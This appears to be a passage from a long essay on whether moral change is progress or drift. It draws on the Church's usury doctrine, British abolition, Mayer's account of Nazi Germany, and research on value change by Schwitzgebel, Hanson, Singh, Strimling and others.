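In *Development in Moral Doctrine*, John T. Noonan (1993) describes how the Church taught, from at least 1150 to 1550, that anyone who sought a profit on a loan committed a mortal sin. "Usury" now usually means charging too much interest, but theologians then used it to mean charging any interest. The rule applied whether the borrower was starving or was a merchant raising money for a venture. Even a lender who hoped for something extra was guilty of "mental usury".

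The ban on usury had strong support from scripture and the Church. In the Latin Bible, Jesus tells his followers to lend "hoping nothing thereby", and Ezekiel lists usury alongside robbery and idolatry. Noonan (1966) recounts in *Authority, Usury and Contraception* that a general council of 1139 cut usurers off from the consolations of the Church, and that another in 1179 refused Christian burial to notorious ones. In the early fourteenth century the Council of Vienne told the Church to punish as a heretic anyone who stubbornly denied that usury was a sin. When an archbishop of Palermo asked to suspend the ban so that he could ransom captives from the Saracens, Pope Alexander III refused.

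But some ways of making money from money were lawful. In 1450 an investor could share the profits of a partnership if he also shared its risks, or he could buy an annuity. A lender could claim compensation for a loss he had actually suffered. Later theologians built on these permissions.

| Date | What lenders could do | Who accepted it, and on what ground |
|---|---|---|
| By 1450 | Claim compensation for a loss that the loan caused | Canon lawyers generally, because helping someone should not leave the lender worse off |
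| 15th and 16th centuries | Charge for profit they gave up by lending | Many theologians, after debate, because a missed profit is also a loss |
| 16th century | Earn a fixed return through the "triple contract" | Johann Eck and a number of Jesuits, because each of its three parts was already lawful |
| 1822–1836 | Take the legal rate of interest and still receive absolution | Roman authorities advising confessors, who left the question of principle open |
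| 1917 | Contract for the legal rate | The Church's new code of law, provided the rate was not excessive |

The Institute for Human Ecology's *A Thomistic Approach to Usury* illustrates the first two steps with a woman who has set money aside to register early for an event at a discount. If she lends the money to a friend and later has to pay full price, she may ask the friend for the difference. If she instead takes the money out of her business to lend it, she may charge for the profit it would have made there. According to *The Church and Usury*, canon lawyers called compensation for loss *interesse* to distinguish it from usury.

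The second permission turned out to be much broader, because almost anyone with cash in a trading city could have used it profitably. In 1605 the Jesuit Leonard Lessius, who had studied the merchants of Antwerp, concluded that lenders there could charge simply for being without their money.

The triple contract achieved the same result in another way. Suppose an investor puts 1,000 florins into a merchant's business and expects about 120 a year, with some risk of losing everything. He gives up 40 of the 120 in return for insurance on his capital, and exchanges the remaining uncertain 80 for a guaranteed 50. Partnership, insurance and the sale of an uncertain profit were each lawful. Together they gave the investor his 1,000 florins back and 5 per cent a year, which is hard to tell apart from a loan at interest.

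Not everyone accepted this. In 1586 Sixtus V condemned partnerships that guaranteed one partner's capital, and in 1745 Benedict XIV repeated, in the encyclical *Vix pervenit*, that a loan by itself gives no right to profit. The historian Vismara describes long disputes between rigorists and probabilists. Probabilists held that a person may act on a moral opinion with respectable support even if the stricter opinion has more. Under that principle, a few learned defenders could be enough to make a new contract permissible, and later theologians could build on it. Burke (2020), summarizing Noonan's longer history in *Usury Redux*, dates the change in confessors' practice to 1822–1836. In those years, well before giving anything like approval, Rome told priests not to trouble penitents who took legal interest, so long as they were willing to obey any later ruling.

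A theologian of 1450 would have rejected the ordinary savings account because people open one in the hope of profit. He would probably still have thought that its users had a morality, though a lax one, since he knew that civil laws had long permitted interest and that Deuteronomy let the Israelites charge it to foreigners.

### Whether the principle changed

Noonan concedes that the old rule against profiting from a loan without a just title, meaning a separate reason such as a loss, may still formally stand. But people now assume that lenders have such a title, so the rule no longer stops anyone. He concludes that the Church replaced the principle that a loan confers no right to profit with another it already held, which was based on the lender's situation instead of the loan.

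Cardinal Avery Dulles disagreed. In *Development or Reversal?*, his First Things review of a later book by Noonan, he took Noonan to be claiming that the Church had reversed its teaching in several areas of morals. Dulles held that the principles of social teaching stay constant, while the rules that apply them change with society. The Distributist Review's *Is Usury Still a Sin?* likewise defines usury as interest charged solely because a loan was made. On this account, a medieval lender whose coins would otherwise have sat in a chest lost nothing by lending them, but a modern lender gives up the chance to buy shares, and the same principle lets her charge for that loss.

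This explains much, but not everything. Merchants in 1450 had plenty of uses for money, yet the ban covered loans to them too, and theologians still disagreed about forgone profit. The medieval rule also governed what lenders hoped for, and new investment opportunities don't explain why the Church stopped asking about those hopes. Both sides have a stake in the answer. Crisis Magazine's *Did the Church Change Its Doctrine on Usury?* reports that in the 1950s and 1960s, Catholics who wanted the Church to accept contraception cited usury as a precedent, and that others later cited it in arguments about communion for divorced people.

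Noonan finds the same pattern in religious freedom. For more than 1,200 years, popes and theologians taught that rulers should suppress heresy. In 1965 the Second Vatican Council declared that everyone has a right to religious freedom. Archbishop Marcel Lefebvre told the council that this was "a new law" that came from Hobbes, Locke and Rousseau. Most of the bishops who outvoted him had grown up with the same doctrine, but they thought the new teaching was faithful to the Gospel. So even people with the same starting values may disagree about whether an endpoint is a betrayal of those values.

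In each of Noonan's examples, the principle that prevailed was already part of Christian teaching. This is weak evidence that the tradition was correcting itself, because Christianity is so old and large that someone who wanted to defend almost any change could probably find a principle in it to support that change.

### How Britain turned against slavery

*Antislavery in What We Owe the Future* (Wyman-McCarthy, 2023) says that most eighteenth-century Britons who thought about the slave trade at all saw it as an unalterable fact of how the world worked. But they didn't necessarily think it was right. In *Making Sense of Moral Change*, an interview about his history of British abolitionism, Christopher Leslie Brown says that almost every ethical tradition has called slavery "against nature" in some form. People found excuses, such as the legal theory that a slave was a prisoner of war whose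 captor had spared his life. Brown compares this to how many people now eat meat knowing that it involves cruelty.

Others defended slavery outright. Bishop Bossuet, a leading French theologian of the late seventeenth century, said that condemning it would mean condemning the Holy Spirit, who, through St Paul, had ordered slaves to remain as they were. Noonan reports that as late as 1866 the Holy Office in Rome ruled that buying and selling slaves was not contrary to natural law.

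The early steps took place among the Quakers, some of whom had owned slaves since arriving in America. Brown says purists in the movement came to see slaveholding as un-Quaker, and that giving it up became a test of membership. The American Revolution then made slavery a political issue, with American patriots blaming British slave merchants and the British blaming American planters. In 1787 a small group founded a society in London to abolish the slave trade, and within a few years there were petitions from all over the country and a boycott of slave-grown sugar. Fear of the French Revolution held the campaign back, but Parliament banned the trade in 1807.

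Most campaigners expected slavery itself to decline after that, but it didn't. They proposed registering slaves to stop smuggling, and then tried to make slavery milder, but the planters would not cooperate. The campaigners pressed for gradual emancipation only after this failed, and for immediate emancipation later. Parliament passed an emancipation act in 1833 and paid the slave owners £20 million, about 40 per cent of the Treasury's annual expenditure.

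This differs from the story of Gandhi and the pills. The campaigners went further because the previous measure had failed to do what they wanted, and they had reason to do so whether or not that measure had changed them. Some of them surely became more radical along the way. But someone who had disliked slavery in 1787 and learned what happened after 1807 could have supported emancipation without changing their values.

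The people who approved of the steps had mixed reasons. Wyman-McCarthy mentions Evangelicals who hoped to make piety fashionable, and Brown describes Thomas Clarkson, whom he considers the movement's most important figure in England, as a young man out to make his name. Brown doesn't think these motives made them insincere. The planters never approved. Brown notes that the abolitionists did not really ask enslaved people what they wanted, but enslaved people made part of it clear through a rebellion in Jamaica in 1831–32, which helped to convince members of Parliament that slavery was a danger to the colonies.

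Bossuet would have condemned the Slavery Abolition Act of 1833. An ordinary Briton of 1750 might have thought it more reckless than wicked. The abolitionists might have rejected what came later, since Brown says nearly all of them believed in racial inferiority, and none expected freed slaves to be fully equal.

### Was abolition bound to happen?

William MacAskill argues in *What We Owe the Future* (2022) that we should take seriously the possibility that slavery could have survived if campaigners had acted differently. If so, today's consensus against it is path-dependent. Otherwise, the order of events and the accidents along the way affected only when slavery ended.

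He first rejects the historian Eric Williams's argument in *Capitalism and Slavery* (1944) that Britain gave up slavery because the West Indian colonies were becoming unprofitable. Research in the 1970s, above all by Seymour Drescher, showed that the colonies were still very profitable. In the years before abolition, British colonies produced more sugar than the rest of the world combined. After abolition, the price of sugar in Britain rose by about half. Britain also spent almost 2 per cent of its national income a year between 1807 and 1867 on suppressing other countries' slave trades, which would be hard to explain if the industry was already dying.

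Machines might have replaced slaves eventually, but MacAskill doubts they would have replaced all of them. Growers were slow to mechanise cotton and sugar cane harvesting. Many slaves were domestic servants, and in ancient Greece some worked in banking or managed workshops.

A stronger case that abolition was inevitable starts from ideas. According to MacAskill, the historian David Eltis holds that liberal and free-market thought in north-western Europe made abolition very likely, because people who believed in equal rights would find slavery increasingly hard to defend. Wyman-McCarthy adds that Williams's argument about free-market ideology lasted better than his argument about profits. MacAskill answers that people can live with an inconsistency for a very long time. The United States drafted men to fight in Vietnam, and its constitution still allows forced labour as a punishment for crime.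 Forced labour also returned in the twentieth century, with around eleven million forced labourers in Nazi Germany during the war and six million in Stalin's camps at their peak.

MacAskill relies heavily on Brown's book *Moral Capital* (2006), which calls the British abolition movement a historical accident. If the American colonies had stayed in the empire, the planters' lobby would have been larger and the government more afraid of offending it. In France, people came to associate abolition with revolutionary violence. Wyman-McCarthy points out that for Brown, the accident was the political situation after the American war, whereas MacAskill stresses what a few activists chose to do in it.

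In the later interview Brown is more cautious. He still denies that modernisation leads naturally to abolition, and thinks slavery could have lasted well into the twentieth century. But he says he is not calling abolition unlikely or highly contingent. If Clarkson had died of smallpox at six, a different abolition movement might still have formed. Brown even thinks Massachusetts might have outlawed slavery without the Revolution.

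The philosopher Eric Schliesser (2022), in *On What We Owe the Future, Part 2*, complains that MacAskill tells a story about moral entrepreneurs and leaves out revolution, war and the buying off of slave owners. He also thinks MacAskill plays down earlier antislavery thought, including that of Adam Smith and possibly the early Stoics, and ignores the many cultures that did without slaves. Schliesser doesn't argue that abolition was inevitable, but if he is right, slavery could have ended in more ways than through a campaign in London, and it is less plausible that abolition depended entirely on that campaign.

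Haiti is the clearest challenge to Brown's claim that no country abolished slavery without the example or the force of the British Empire. Enslaved people there rose in 1791, defeated the armies sent against them and founded a state without slavery in 1804, three years before Britain banned even the slave trade. Brown might reply that this revolt freed one colony, and that slave revolts elsewhere had failed to end slavery for thousands of years.

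### What would settle the question

The most useful evidence would be antislavery movements that arose in several places without contact, which MacAskill says would strongly suggest that something common to those places was producing them. But the known movements were in contact. Jacques Pierre Brissot, for example, founded the French abolitionist society after visiting London and meeting Clarkson. Even the papal condemnation of the slave trade in 1839 is not clear evidence of independent origin, since a review of Noonan's *A Church That Can and Cannot Change* connects it with diplomatic pressure and British trade interests.

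If liberal and commercial ideas were enough to turn a society against slavery, the Netherlands should have turned against it early. It was among the most commercial and tolerant countries in Europe, yet it abolished slavery in its Caribbean colonies only in 1863. Brown doubts that the Dutch, the French or the Portuguese would have had domestic movements against their slave trades without British pressure. The Dutch case is probably the best evidence against Eltis's view, although the Dutch may merely have been slow.

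Reversals could also distinguish the two views. If modern societies tend toward abolition, they should return to it after a setback, even without outside pressure. France abolished slavery in its colonies in 1794, restored it under Napoleon in 1802, and abolished it for good in 1848. That fits the prediction, but by 1848 Britain had been pressing other countries toward abolition for decades.

Part of the disagreement is about time, since "abolition was inevitable" could mean by 1900 or by 2900. MacAskill allows that history may move toward justice so slowly that abolition was still contingent over centuries. The Dutch delay and the evidence against the economic explanation make it hard to defend confidence that abolition was inevitable by 1900, but they have almost no bearing on whether it was inevitable by 2900.

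Even if abolition depended on chance events, that would not show it was drift. Alexander Fleming discovered penicillin because mould happened to contaminate a dish, but penicillin still cures infections. Enslaved people's judgement of slavery also did not depend on the success of abolition, since they were trying to escape long before Parliament opposed slavery.

### Getting used to Nazi rule

For *They Thought They Were Free* (1955), the American journalist Milton Mayer interviewed ten men in a small Hessian town after the war about their lives under the Nazis. Writers on gradual moral change often quote a passage from the book. The speaker is a colleague of Mayer's, not one of the ten. He is a scholar of medieval German who says he was against National Socialism in principle.

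He remembers a long series of small measures, each "only a little worse" than the last. Everyone waited for one great shock that would make people resist together, and it never came. He thinks millions would have been appalled if the gassing of the Jews in 1943 had followed directly on the "German Firm" stickers in shop windows in 1933. But hundreds of steps came between, and someone who had not resisted one step found it hard to say why he should resist the next.

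In 1933 the Nazi government suspended civil liberties, organised a boycott of Jewish shops, dismissed most Jewish civil servants and banned all other parties. The Nuremberg Laws of 1935 took away Jews' citizenship and forbade them to marry other Germans. In November 1938 Nazi gangs burned synagogues and killed Jews across the country. Deportations from Germany to the east began in the autumn of 1941, and by 1942 the regime was murdering people by gas on a vast scale.

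These steps were not all small. Germany went from a damaged democracy to a one-party state in under six months. Mayer's colleague was also speaking after the defeat, when it was comforting for an educated German to believe that "nobody could have noticed". He admits that he and his friends had not wanted to think. His testimony can't establish that people overlook wrongdoing that grows gradually, though psychologists have since tested this in the laboratory.

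He disliked each step but put up with it, partly because he was afraid and partly because he was uncertain, since colleagues called him an alarmist and he couldn't prove where things were heading. He had also grown comfortable. He says he lived "with new morals, new principles" and accepted things his father could not have imagined. Then one day his small son said "Jewish swine", and he suddenly saw how much had changed.

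His shame shows that at least some of his old values had survived. Under the definitions used for moral change, his case is mostly one of regress that he recognised late, rather than one of locally endorsed steps. His son had never held the earlier values, so the insult didn't conflict with anything he believed. Had the regime lasted, a generation like him might have sincerely approved of things their parents had only tolerated.

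Mayer's ten men, whom the colleague calls "little men", were not opposed to Nazism in principle. A reviewer on Fourmilab concludes from the book that Nazism was a mass movement with a broad base of supporters who were not fanatics, but ten men from one town are too few to show how broad that base was. In March 1933, 44 per cent of voters chose the Nazis in an election the party had already made unfair. Many others came to support them when unemployment fell. Historians still disagree about the balance between popular support and terror. Robert Gellately emphasises popular support and the readiness of ordinary people to inform on their neighbours, Richard Evans emphasises terror, and Götz Aly argues that the regime bought loyalty with property stolen from Jews and from occupied countries.

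The regime's own behaviour suggests that approval had limits. It murdered disabled patients in secret, and when Bishop Clemens von Galen denounced the killings from the pulpit in August 1941, Hitler officially halted the programme, although the murders went on less openly. The government also tried to conceal the extermination of the Jews, which it would have had less reason to do if it had expected most Germans to approve.

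Approval probably explains more of the early steps in Nazi Germany than of the late ones. Many Germans welcomed the end of party politics and accepted discrimination, some because a dismissed colleague left a vacancy. During the war, protest could get people killed. Most Germans of 1932 would have rejected the death camps, and very likely so would many Germans of 1942 if they had been asked and could have answered safely. A government with its own aims also directed the sequence, so this is a poor model of drift. It is better evidence for the narrower claim that people who object to each step may still fail to stop a long series of them.

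### Gods, ancestors and the dead

People often treat the histories of usury and slavery as part of a larger story, in which moral concern gradually extends from family to nation to humanity and finally to animals. The philosopher Peter Singer called this the expanding circle. The essayist Gwern Branwen argues in *The Narrowing Circle* that the story omits everyone who has dropped out of the circle.

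The gods are his first example. In Herodotus, a messenger meets the god Pan on the road, and Pan complains that Athens neglects him. The Athenians take the report seriously and make amends. Gods owned temples, treasures and slaves, and statesmen consulted them before acting, whereas almost nobody in the West today considers what Pan wants.

The dead also receive much less moral concern than they once did. Families used to make offerings to their ancestors and keep land because the ancestors were buried in it, whereas many people now can't name their great-grandparents. When William of Wykeham founded New College, Oxford, in 1379, he provided ten chaplains, three clerks and sixteen choristers, largely so that they would pray for his soul. The college now has one chaplain and says two prayers for him a year. English law also forbids most bequests that would tie up property forever. Branwen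 adds prisoners in solitary confinement to the groups that have lost concern, and suggests that concern for future generations may have shrunk. Societies have gone back and forth over infanticide and abortion, so concern for infants and the unborn shows no steady trend in either direction.

The obvious reply is that people changed their minds about facts. Branwen quotes C. S. Lewis, who argued that we don't burn witches because we don't think there are any, and that a man is not humane for giving up mousetraps once he believes his house has no mice. Likewise, someone who stops sacrificing to Pan because they no longer believe Pan exists has not become callous toward him. The Athenians would be horrified by our impiety, but if Pan does not exist, their horror would come from a factual mistake.

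Branwen thinks this reply is too convenient, because it defines away whatever has been excluded and counts only the additions. He also points out that most people still profess some religion, yet many treat sacred things lightly. Icelanders may protest that a road will disturb the elves, but the builders go ahead. If people still believe in supernatural beings and merely care less about them, a change in factual belief can't be the whole explanation. But weak belief may be a kind of factual doubt that people don't like to admit.

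Obligations to the dead are his best case. Everyone agrees that Wykeham lived, paid for prayers and expected to get them. His successors may doubt that prayers do him any good, which is a change of factual belief, but whether they still owe him the prayers is a moral question. They evidently think they owe him less than he supposed. Wykeham would object, and learning more about the afterlife would not clearly settle whether he was right.

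Some of the other examples are weaker. Branwen mentions that medieval courts tried rats and insects and sometimes acquitted them, but putting an animal on trial does not necessarily show concern for it. The treatment of prisoners has not simply worsened either, since earlier states flogged and mutilated them.

A reader called jlkirsch objected that Singer wanted people to get rid of bias, such as caring less about a murder because it happened abroad, and never meant them to care about everything. This defends Singer's ethics against Branwen's criticism, since an impartial person can ignore Pan, but it doesn't defend the historical claim that concern has grown steadily. If we count only beings that nearly everyone agrees can suffer, the circle of concern has probably widened for human beings over the last few centuries. But this measure uses a modern idea of who matters, and an Athenian or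 a medieval bishop would have counted differently.

### One history, chosen with hindsight

People study usury and slavery because the outcomes would have surprised those who were there at the beginning. Cases chosen for that reason can't show how often small changes lead to a result that people at the start would have rejected. To find out, a historian might take a confessor's manual from 1450 and trace views of every sin in it to the present. Views of usury would turn out to have changed greatly, but views of murder, theft and perjury, which books about moral change rarely discuss, would not.

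Hindsight also affects which events count as steps. Seen from 1833, the plan to make slavery milder looks like a stage on the way to emancipation. If the planters had cooperated with the plan, historians might now describe it as a humane reform that saved slavery, and they might see the campaigners of 1787 as the reform's unintentional founders.

The deeper difficulty is that history happened only once. Brown guesses how abolition would have fared without the American Revolution, but he says of counterfactuals in general that there is "no way to know" how things would have gone. Comparing societies partly makes up for this, and it works a little better for usury than for slavery. Judaism and Islam also restrict lending at interest, and people in both traditions found ways to do business under the ban. Jewish lenders can write a loan as a partnership, much as in the triple contract, and Islamic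 banks buy goods and resell them to the customer at a higher price, payable later. Three traditions with different authorities arrived at similar devices, which suggests that commerce was pushing all of them in the same direction. But their members also traded with one another and read some of the same texts, so the three cases are not independent. Slavery offers even less to compare, because Britain, after turning against it, spent the next sixty years making other countries do the same.

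## Whether measured value change has a direction

Historians who pick cases such as usury and slavery choose them with hindsight. In *Does the Arc of History Bend Toward Justice*, Schwitzgebel outlines a way to track a culture's values as a whole. He imagines 26 dimensions of value, labelled A to Z, on which a culture can score from −1 to +1. A society that treats racial equality as a great good might score +0.8 on that dimension, while one that thinks people ought to favour their own race might score −0.3. A society that regards sexual purity as a matter of taste would score 0 for purity.

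On the random-walk theory, scores shift by chance. On the arc-of-history theory, each dimension has a best score, and societies tend to move toward it. If the best score is +0.8, a society that starts at −0.6 might move to −0.4, then to −0.1, back to −0.2, and then to +0.2.

To decide between the theories, Schwitzgebel would look for magnetic values and for lasting trends. A value is magnetic if societies near it tend to stay there and tend to return if they stray. A trend supports the idea of a moral arc if it appears in many cultures and lasts for centuries. If values only wander, no position should be hard to leave, and on any dimension some cultures should be rising while others fall.

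Values could pass both tests for reasons unrelated to moral truth. One of Schwitzgebel's readers suggested that groups that cooperate on a larger scale outcompete smaller ones, so solidarity spreads from clans to tribes to nations. Another, Mike McNally, thought societies settle on whatever norms hold people together given their technology. In his view, slavery worked well enough when muscles supplied most of the energy, but an economy that needs millions of educated specialists suffers if it excludes so many people. McNally was willing to call the result justice, but his account implies that the trend would reverse if technology made educated people unnecessary.

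### How wandering values seem to approach the present

Suppose a value's score moves up or down by 0.1 each decade with equal probability, independently of its other moves. The typical (root-mean-square) difference between its scores at two dates is then 0.1 times the square root of the number of decades between them.

| Years before the present | Typical difference from today's score |
|---|---|
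| 400 | 0.63 |
| 300 | 0.55 |
| 200 | 0.45 |
| 100 | 0.32 |
| 0 | 0 |

As with the coin tosses, values seem to move steadily toward those of the present. Someone living four centuries ago who could see the future would see values grow more different from their own, and would think that values were moving steadily away from the right ones.

On a single dimension, chance often hides the pattern, because a value may drift away and return. With 26 dimensions, the pattern is clear. If we ignore the ends of the scale, the straight-line distance between a society's values at two dates is typically about 1.6 after one century and 3.2 after four, and it seldom differs from these figures by more than a third. People who compare their whole outlook with their ancestors' will therefore see past values approach their own fairly smoothly, whether or not there was any progress.

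Because the scale has ends, the typical difference on one dimension stops growing after a few thousand years, at about 0.8. Very ancient societies would therefore all look about equally distant from us.

Agreement among separate cultures is better evidence. If ten cultures changed independently and at random, the chance that all ten would move the same way on a given dimension is 1 in 512. The chance of this happening on at least one of the 26 dimensions is about 5 per cent. But cultures copy each other. If the ten cultures form two blocs, and each bloc moves together, the chance that all ten move the same way on a given dimension rises to 1 in 2.

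A commenter on Schwitzgebel's post suggested that values might follow a random walk with momentum, in which a value that has been rising is likely to keep rising. Suppose each decade's move has a 90 per cent chance of going the same way as the last. The average run in one direction then lasts a century, and the typical difference after a century is 0.74 instead of 0.32. Nothing favoured that direction at the start, but people living through the run would see a trend that outlasted them. Schwitzgebel agreed that this could happen, which is partly why he prefers to compare cultures with one another rather than look at one culture over time. Opinion polls also call for caution, because hardly any series of polls on moral questions is as long as one such run.

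### Hanson's case that selection has weakened

Robin Hanson thinks values are less constrained than they used to be. *Our Big Oops* compares a culture to a car on a winding road, which stays on the road only if the driver sees and steers well enough for the speed and the bends. In his view, natural selection among cultures used to do the steering. People copied the habits of those around them, and groups with bad habits died out or lost their land to neighbours with better habits. He argues that this process has since got worse in every respect that matters.

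| | Three hundred years ago | Today |
|---|---|---|
| Variety | Hundreds of thousands of largely separate peasant cultures | A few hundred national cultures, under one worldwide elite culture |
| Selection | War, famine and epidemics often destroyed cultures | Cultures hardly ever die, and differences in birth rates do most of the selecting |
| Surroundings | Population doubled about once in a thousand years | The world economy doubles in less than twenty years |
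| Change from within | Peasants resisted new customs | People admire activists who change customs |

Hanson worries about norms that nobody can change alone. For example, a couple who would like to marry at twenty and have five children must still live among people who expect them to spend their twenties studying. He exempts technology and business, where one firm can try something new and others can copy it if it is profitable.

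*Beware Moral Fashion* gives Hanson's account of what now drives these norms. People gain status by joining a new fashion early, and they leave it when too many others have joined. Fashions flourish where people disagree about how to weigh different merits, as they do with clothes and politics. They hardly exist for screws, because engineers agree on what a good screw does. People refuse to wear clothes that are too uncomfortable, which limits how far clothing fashions can go. Hanson sees no similar limit on morals, so he describes moral fashion as a random walk in a space with few boundaries.

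The harm he has in mind is losing the ability to survive. His main evidence is falling birth rates, and he thinks rising mental illness, drug addiction and excessive spending on schools and medicine may be further signs. If present trends continue, he expects the world's population to shrink, innovation to stop, and small religious groups with many children to become dominant. North America has roughly 400,000 Amish, and if their number keeps doubling every twenty years, there will be about 400 million in two centuries.

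*Trying to understand Hanson's Cultural Drift argument* asks from whose standpoint it would be bad if liberal societies had too few children and the Amish replaced them, since selection among cultures would then be working just as Hanson thinks it should. Hanson replied that people value things about their own culture that would disappear with it, as Romans who loved Rome had reason to resist its replacement by a Christian culture. He added that the fall of a worldwide culture would do widespread damage. This answer makes sense, but it judges the future by the values people have now. *Considerations on Cultural Drift* suspects that this reasoning is circular, because on Hanson's own account the wish to protect cherished values from selection is what made the culture unfit.

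Other critics doubt Hanson's forecast. He relies on economic models in which fewer people produce fewer ideas, but Charles Jones, who built one of the best known, says his own results are not a forecast. Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson, who pioneered the study of cultural evolution, think science now depends less on the number of people because universities and laboratories have made discovery routine. Hanson answers that Boyd doesn't know the relevant economics. One reader pointed out that the Amish may change as they multiply. If some became liberal, they might recreate the society they had replaced.

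Another reader asked why Hanson calls the change random, since it seems to head toward utilitarianism. Hanson allows that the random walk may favour one direction. He suspects that people in rich and safe societies are returning to the ways of foragers, with more leisure, travel, promiscuity and democracy and less religion, war and self-control. A worldwide trend toward tolerance would therefore fit his theory as well as it fits an arc toward justice.

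Even if Hanson is right about everything else, selection never favoured values for being good. Many cultures that survived famine and conquest kept slaves or serfs. He describes a weaker link between values and survival, which would be a moral loss only if survival had tended to keep values close to the right ones.

### Traditions that people keep reinventing

Different societies seem to converge on some customs. In *Subjective selection, super-attractors, and the origins of the cultural manifold*, the anthropologist Manvir Singh (2025) argues that people with no culture, left in an empty habitat, would eventually develop shamans, hero stories, dance songs, gods who punish wrongdoers, and procedures for justice. He calls such traditions "super-attractors". People everywhere want to heal the sick, soothe babies and get others to cooperate. They try things out and keep whatever seems to work,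 so they arrive at similar traditions without having to copy one another.

Societies can converge on a tradition because it seems to work, even when it doesn't. In one sample of 47 societies, more than 90 per cent had shamans, though Singh sees little evidence that shamans deliver the benefits claimed for them. He thinks they flourish because illness and weather are frightening and unpredictable, people would rather do something than nothing, and someone who fasts and falls into trances looks as if he might have unusual powers.

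Singh's account of justice comes closer to ethics. Human societies tend to penalize wrongdoers, compensate victims, keep the penalty in proportion to the wrong and follow a set procedure. He thinks people developed these institutions largely because victims won't cooperate again with someone who has wronged them until that person has been penalized. This somewhat supports Sauer's claim that people everywhere share their most basic values. It doesn't explain much about changes such as the abolition of slavery, because many societies with all four features also kept slaves.

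*Behavioral and Brain Sciences* published 27 commentaries on the article in July 2026. One of them, *Moral progress as a counter-attractor* (2026), argues that Singh's model explains why cultures converge but not moral progress. On this view, people departed on principle from what suited their own group when they gave moral status to outsiders or abandoned cruel punishments, and empathy, reflection and supportive institutions made this possible.

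If that is right, looking for magnetic values could be misleading. The best values might be hard to maintain, and a society that went back to torture would appear to be returning to its natural position. The commentary's view also requires a way to tell good departures from bad ones, since parents who let a child die because their religion forbids blood transfusions are also acting on principle and against their own interests.

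*Subjective selection needs socially transmitted goals and culturally evolving problems* questions whether people's goals stay the same. People learn many of their goals from others, and these goals change over time. William of Wykeham's chaplains served his goal of shortening his time in purgatory, which few founders of colleges now share. If goals change, the traditions that attract people will change too, and societies may converge for a while and then move apart.

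### Arguments that persuade both sides

American opinion has moved in a fairly consistent direction for decades. Stockholm University's *New scientific model can predict moral and political development* describes a theory of why, published in 2019 by Pontus Strimling and three colleagues. They asked people which kinds of argument apply to each side of 74 moral issues, such as that an act harms someone, is unfair, defies authority or is impure, and compared the answers with 44 years of polls. Positions better supported by arguments about harm and fairness gained ground among both liberals and conservatives, and those with a larger advantage gained faster.

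Same-sex marriage gained support quickly because its supporters could appeal to fairness, while its opponents relied mostly on authority and purity. Opinion on euthanasia changed more slowly because both sides had powerful arguments.

The theory assumes that liberals and conservatives both respond to arguments about harm and fairness, but that only conservatives respond much to authority, loyalty and purity. *Predicting how US public opinion on moral issues will change* says that a position has an "argument advantage" if people can defend it more easily with arguments that everybody accepts. A simplified example shows how this could produce a trend. Suppose 20 per cent of people support a reform, and each year its supporters win over 3 per cent of their opponents and lose 1 per cent of their own side. Support reaches about 51 per cent after twenty years and eventually settles at 75 per cent.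 It would converge on that level from any starting point, without any outside event.

Researchers have tested some of these assumptions. Jansson and Strimling (2025), in *Susceptibility to Moral Arguments Among Liberals and Conservatives*, gave 375 people arguments about nine issues. Arguments about harm and fairness could sway people of all political views, whereas arguments from authority, loyalty and purity could sway conservatives. People also seem to agree about which arguments support which opinions, even when they disagree about the opinions. *Different Populations Agree on Which Moral Arguments Underlie Which Opinions* compared men with women, liberals with conservatives and younger with older people, and included samples from the United States, the United Kingdom, Israel and Brazil.

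Strimling, Eriksson and colleagues (2025), in *Global directions of change in moral norms*, extended the theory beyond America. They used repeated surveys in 94 societies to estimate the global direction and speed of change on 33 issues, and compared these with the arguments people offer on each side. They added liberty to the theory's list of concerns with wide appeal, which already included harm and fairness. They also registered their plan in advance, which makes it harder to adjust a theory to fit the results.

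If the theory is correct, recent moral change isn't a plain random walk, and people who change their minds do so for reasons they accept. But the theory takes as given which arguments everybody accepts. In 1450 nearly everyone in Europe accepted arguments from scripture, and a study like Strimling's done then would presumably have found that positions with biblical support had the advantage. Persuasion could push opinion steadily in one direction while people agree on what counts as a good reason, then in another once they no longer agree. Showing that moral change has a long-term direction would also require explaining why arguments about harm and fairness came to have the widest appeal, and whether they are likely to keep it.

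### Countries are moving apart

Countries can follow a global trend without becoming more alike. If support for divorce rises by 30 points in Sweden and by 5 in Egypt, both have moved in the same direction, but the gap between them has grown by 25 points.

In *Worldwide Divergence of Values*, Joshua Conrad Jackson and Danila Medvedev (2024) analysed the World Values Survey, which asked more than 400,000 people in 76 countries about their values between 1981 and 2022. They found that national averages moved further apart over the period. The gaps grew most for values related to tolerance and self-expression, and especially between rich Western countries and the rest of the world.

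Countries have moved in opposite directions on some questions. When first surveyed, 39 per cent of Australians and 32 per cent of Pakistanis listed obedience as an important quality in a child. In the latest results, the figures were 18 per cent for Australia and 49 per cent for Pakistan. By Schwitzgebel's tests, this is evidence against an arc for obedience, at least so far. Someone who believes in the arc can answer that forty years is a short time and that Pakistan may reverse later, but they should then accept that forty years of growing tolerance in the West is also too short to count as evidence for it.

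These results also count against Hanson's view that national cultures have merged into one. He might reply that he means elites, who attend the same universities and conferences, while the survey covers ordinary people. But on his account elites set the norms that others copy, so ordinary people's values should be converging too, even if they lag behind.

Jackson and Medvedev also found that values in neighbouring countries have become more alike while values worldwide have diverged. If countries increasingly change in regional blocs, the 76 countries provide far fewer than 76 independent tests.

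### Changing minds or changing generations

Public opinion can change even if nobody changes their mind. Suppose a society has three generations of equal size, and 20 per cent of the oldest, 40 per cent of the middle one and 60 per cent of the youngest support a reform. Average support is 40 per cent. Twenty-five years later the oldest have died, the other two generations have kept their opinions, and 80 per cent of a new generation of the same size support the reform. Average support is now 60 per cent.

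To find out how much people change, researchers have to ask the same people more than once. In *Measuring Stability and Change in Personal Culture Using Panel Data*, Kevin Kiley and Stephen Vaisey (2020) used a large American survey that interviewed people three times, two years apart, between 2006 and 2014. Suppose a woman answers 2 and then 4 on a five-point scale. If she has changed her mind, her third answer should be close to 4. If her answers merely vary around a settled view, her first answer predicts the third as well as her second does.

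Kiley and Vaisey applied this idea to 183 questions about attitudes and behaviour. The results were mixed, but fitted settled views better than lasting changes of mind. Most of the change in people's answers was temporary or came from measurement error. Lasting change was somewhat more common among young people and on prominent public issues.

Support for same-sex marriage among American adults rose from about 12 per cent in 1988 to about 46 per cent in 2010. Only about a third of adults were replaced in that time, so generational turnover could explain the whole rise only if nearly all the new adults were in favour and nearly all those who died were opposed. Dawn Baunach (2012), in *Changing Same-Sex Marriage Attitudes in America from 1988 Through 2010*, concluded that most of the rise came from people changing their minds.

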